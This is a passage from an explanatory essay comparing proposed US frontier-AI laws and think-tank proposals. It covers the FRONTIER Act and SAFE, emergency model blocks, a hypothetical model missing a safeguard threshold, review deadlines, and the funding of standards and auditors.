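A large company might take the federal bill's penalties more seriously than California's. Both have a maximum of $1 million per violation, but the federal bill counts each day as a separate violation. A company that left a required assessment out of a report for 60 days could owe up to $60 million.

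The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum rules for frameworks and the licensing rules for verification organisations, using the ordinary federal rulemaking process, in which agencies publish a proposal and take comments. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the post of the official responsible for all this in a single line of its definitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained that employees would have no way to report violations. This is a serious gap because companies would choose their own redactions, and employees are the most likely to notice when a company has hidden too much.

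### Reasons for a block, and the right to contest it

Under the July bill, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even while the company was still developing it (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). On paper, this power is narrower than the one the government used against Fable 5 because the risk must be imminent, but the Secretary would still have to decide what counts as imminent.

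In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE's sponsors promise "due process" but don't explain what a blocked company would receive. A company can usually ask a federal court to review an agency's final order, but that is a slow remedy for a product that may be out of date within a year. A statement of the fault and of what would get the order lifted would be more useful to a developer. Anthropic had no such statement in June.

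Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. If an order expired after 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it, officials would have to review their reasons and evidence every two weeks, and a company could at least plan for the next decision.

### A near miss under two of the bills

Suppose a very large developer has built a model called Osprey. Testers send it 400 requests for help with cyberattacks. The safeguards are supposed to stop at least 95%, or 380, but stop only 376.

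Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would have set the 95% threshold itself and published it long before the test. It would have to comply with that threshold, so it could not release Osprey while the model fell short. It might spend two weeks improving the safeguards, or it might lower the threshold to 93%, release Osprey the same day and publish a justification up to 30 days later, unless the Commerce Department's minimum rules prevented this. The verification organisation could object in its next report, which would go to the company and to officials at the same time. But the Secretary would struggle to justify an emergency order, because four extra failures in 400 would hardly amount to an imminent catastrophe.

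By the day of release, anyone could read that Osprey's safeguards had stopped 94% of the requests, unless the company had redacted the figure. A campaign group could compare the old framework with the new one, see that the company had lowered its threshold and ask why. But the risk of public embarrassment might be the only thing deterring the company from lowering it.

Under SAFE, the government would set the 95% threshold. If officials published it as a rule, the developer would know the number in advance but could not change it. Government evaluators working inside the company could report the shortfall within days, while the engineers were still working on the model. SAFE would then require the developer to fix Osprey before selling it or using it internally.

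Luck would also affect the result, as it does with China's pass marks. Safeguards that stop 95% of such requests on average would stop fewer than 380 out of 400 about 44% of the time. The developer therefore also needs to know how many requests the evaluators will send and whether it can be tested again.

How much the public learned about Osprey under SAFE would depend on how much officials had to publish. The sponsors promise "increased transparency from frontier labs", but here the evaluators would hold the most useful information. If nobody published the result, customers would see the model arrive two weeks late but could not tell whether its result was 94% or 50%. The developer would have a clearer target than under FRONTIER, and Osprey would probably be safer on release, but outsiders might know less about how close it had come to failing.

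### Criteria that go out of date

A threshold written into law may be useless by the time anyone applies it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review their rules for frameworks at least once a year, but a yearly review could easily be too slow for numerical thresholds.

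The bill partly addresses this by letting companies set the numbers and revise them whenever they like. It would also require a verification organisation to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the organisation could lose its licence if they became obsolete. Companies would have at least 180 days after publication to prepare for changes to the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. But officials could only raise those thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

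SAFE has a bigger problem with timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. On the British estimate, models could handle hacking tasks about 14 times as long by then. SAFE would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities, which might slow that growth, but only once that power took effect.

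### Deadlines and unfinished reviews

Developers would like reviewers to have a deadline. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework would require the testing centre to evaluate a model before release, but the company could release it anyway once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a rule binds companies only to the extent that the centre can keep up with its evaluations.

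Suppose the centre has 30 days to review each model, enough time for its staff to finish two thorough reviews, and five companies submit models on the same day. If it reviews two thoroughly, the other three go on sale without a finished review. If it divides its staff equally among the five, each model gets 40% of the work it needs. The centre might then report on time that it had found nothing, and readers could take that as good news.

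The institute thought the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. Sexton would give it at least $100 million a year, up from what he puts at $15 million. More money would help, although five companies could still submit models at once. The law could also let the centre extend a review once, for a fixed number of days, and require it to disclose when a model has gone on sale without a complete review. Companies would then know the latest date a review could end, and an unfinished review would not be mistaken for one that found no problems.

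FRONTIER avoids this difficulty because it doesn't make release depend on a review. The verification organisation assesses the company continuously and must report at least every six months. A model released the day after a report might be on sale for most of six months before the next one. Sexton's main complaint is that the bill doesn't require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a particular model should be blocked.

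### Making review compulsory

Sexton proposes making review compulsory so that reviewers would not depend on companies' goodwill. His scheme would cover every laboratory releasing frontier models in the United States, and a model that failed could not go on sale. He argues that we would never let companies in other dangerous industries opt out of safety checks.

This deals with outright refusal but not with grudging cooperation. A company can obey the law and still take nine days to answer a question, or send a lawyer to a meeting where testers needed an engineer. The July bill tries to prevent this by giving verification organisations timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. It would also require these organisations to describe any important limits on that access in their reports, so that officials could learn of any obstruction.

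Sexton wants evaluations to be "as transparent as practicable", so that the public can understand how officials reach decisions. He doesn't specify which documents they should publish, so his wording would allow officials to publish every score, but probably also to publish nothing. Like the Cato Institute, he worries that a verdict could depend on a company's relationship with the White House.

He sees two ways to organise compulsory vetting, and neither fully solves the problem. If the testing centre decides, a president can pressure it. Private organisations are less exposed to White House pressure, but they depend on fees from the companies they assess and will have less access to classified evidence. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary would still make the final decision to block a model.

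### Independent checks on a classified test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more modest plan that would keep the voluntary framework and its classified benchmark. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation would have research centres that the government funds for its own use, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations. Government agencies would still make the final decisions.

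This would let outside experts examine the test while keeping it secret from developers and the public. A laboratory with cleared staff could discover, for example, that a software fault made 20 of 200 hacking tasks impossible, and tell the NSA before a developer's model got the wrong label. Such mistakes are common in public benchmarks, so a secret one probably contains some too.

The federation concedes that another assessor adds time and cost, but says these centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. This addresses cost well but time less well, because if an assessor needs ten days to examine each model's results, those days must either come out of the government's 30 or be added to the developer's wait. The centres could instead check the benchmark itself every few months, which would find most faulty tasks without delaying any release.

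They are also only partly independent. They don't rely on AI companies for money, which is an advantage over the verification organisations in FRONTIER, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. A researcher who hopes to renew a contract may hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is poor, though the federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as a strength.

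The second half of the plan would do more for openness. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on the function an organisation performs. A regional electricity company could then find out whether it qualified for early access to a covered model, and a rejected company could argue that it met the criteria. This may be the easiest of all the proposed changes, since the administration could make it without Congress.

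### Who pays for the standards

AI companies have also written proposals. Politico published a draft bill by Anthropic in October. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that American brokers fund to regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

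The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), whose three contributors include former AI chiefs from the NSA and NIST, accepts that this could work. Its main concern is funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to some very bad ones. The contributors therefore propose that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software.

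This division is sensible because a company's influence would be hardest to spot in the criteria. If a company paid for a faulty testing program, other engineers could run it and find the fault, but if it paid for a committee that set a refusal threshold at 90% instead of 95%, the result would look like an ordinary technical judgement. Whoever paid for the committee, publishing its reasons and the alternatives it rejected would make such influence easier to detect.

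Neutral funding for the standards would not settle who pays the auditors who apply them. FRONTIER would bar a developer from making its compliance auditor's fee depend on the result, and from hiring an auditor with a financial interest in the company. The developer would still choose the auditor, who would presumably want to be hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) separately proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that companies no longer picked their own.

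The council also raises a difficulty that no funding arrangement can solve. A body with early access to every leading company's models would attract spies, and some of its findings would themselves be secrets. If it withheld too much, it could become an extra intelligence agency without the usual protections. If it avoided sensitive subjects so that it could publish freely, the United States might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

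Frontier developers may have to choose outside auditors before Congress decides on these proposals. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given them until 31 December to hire auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.
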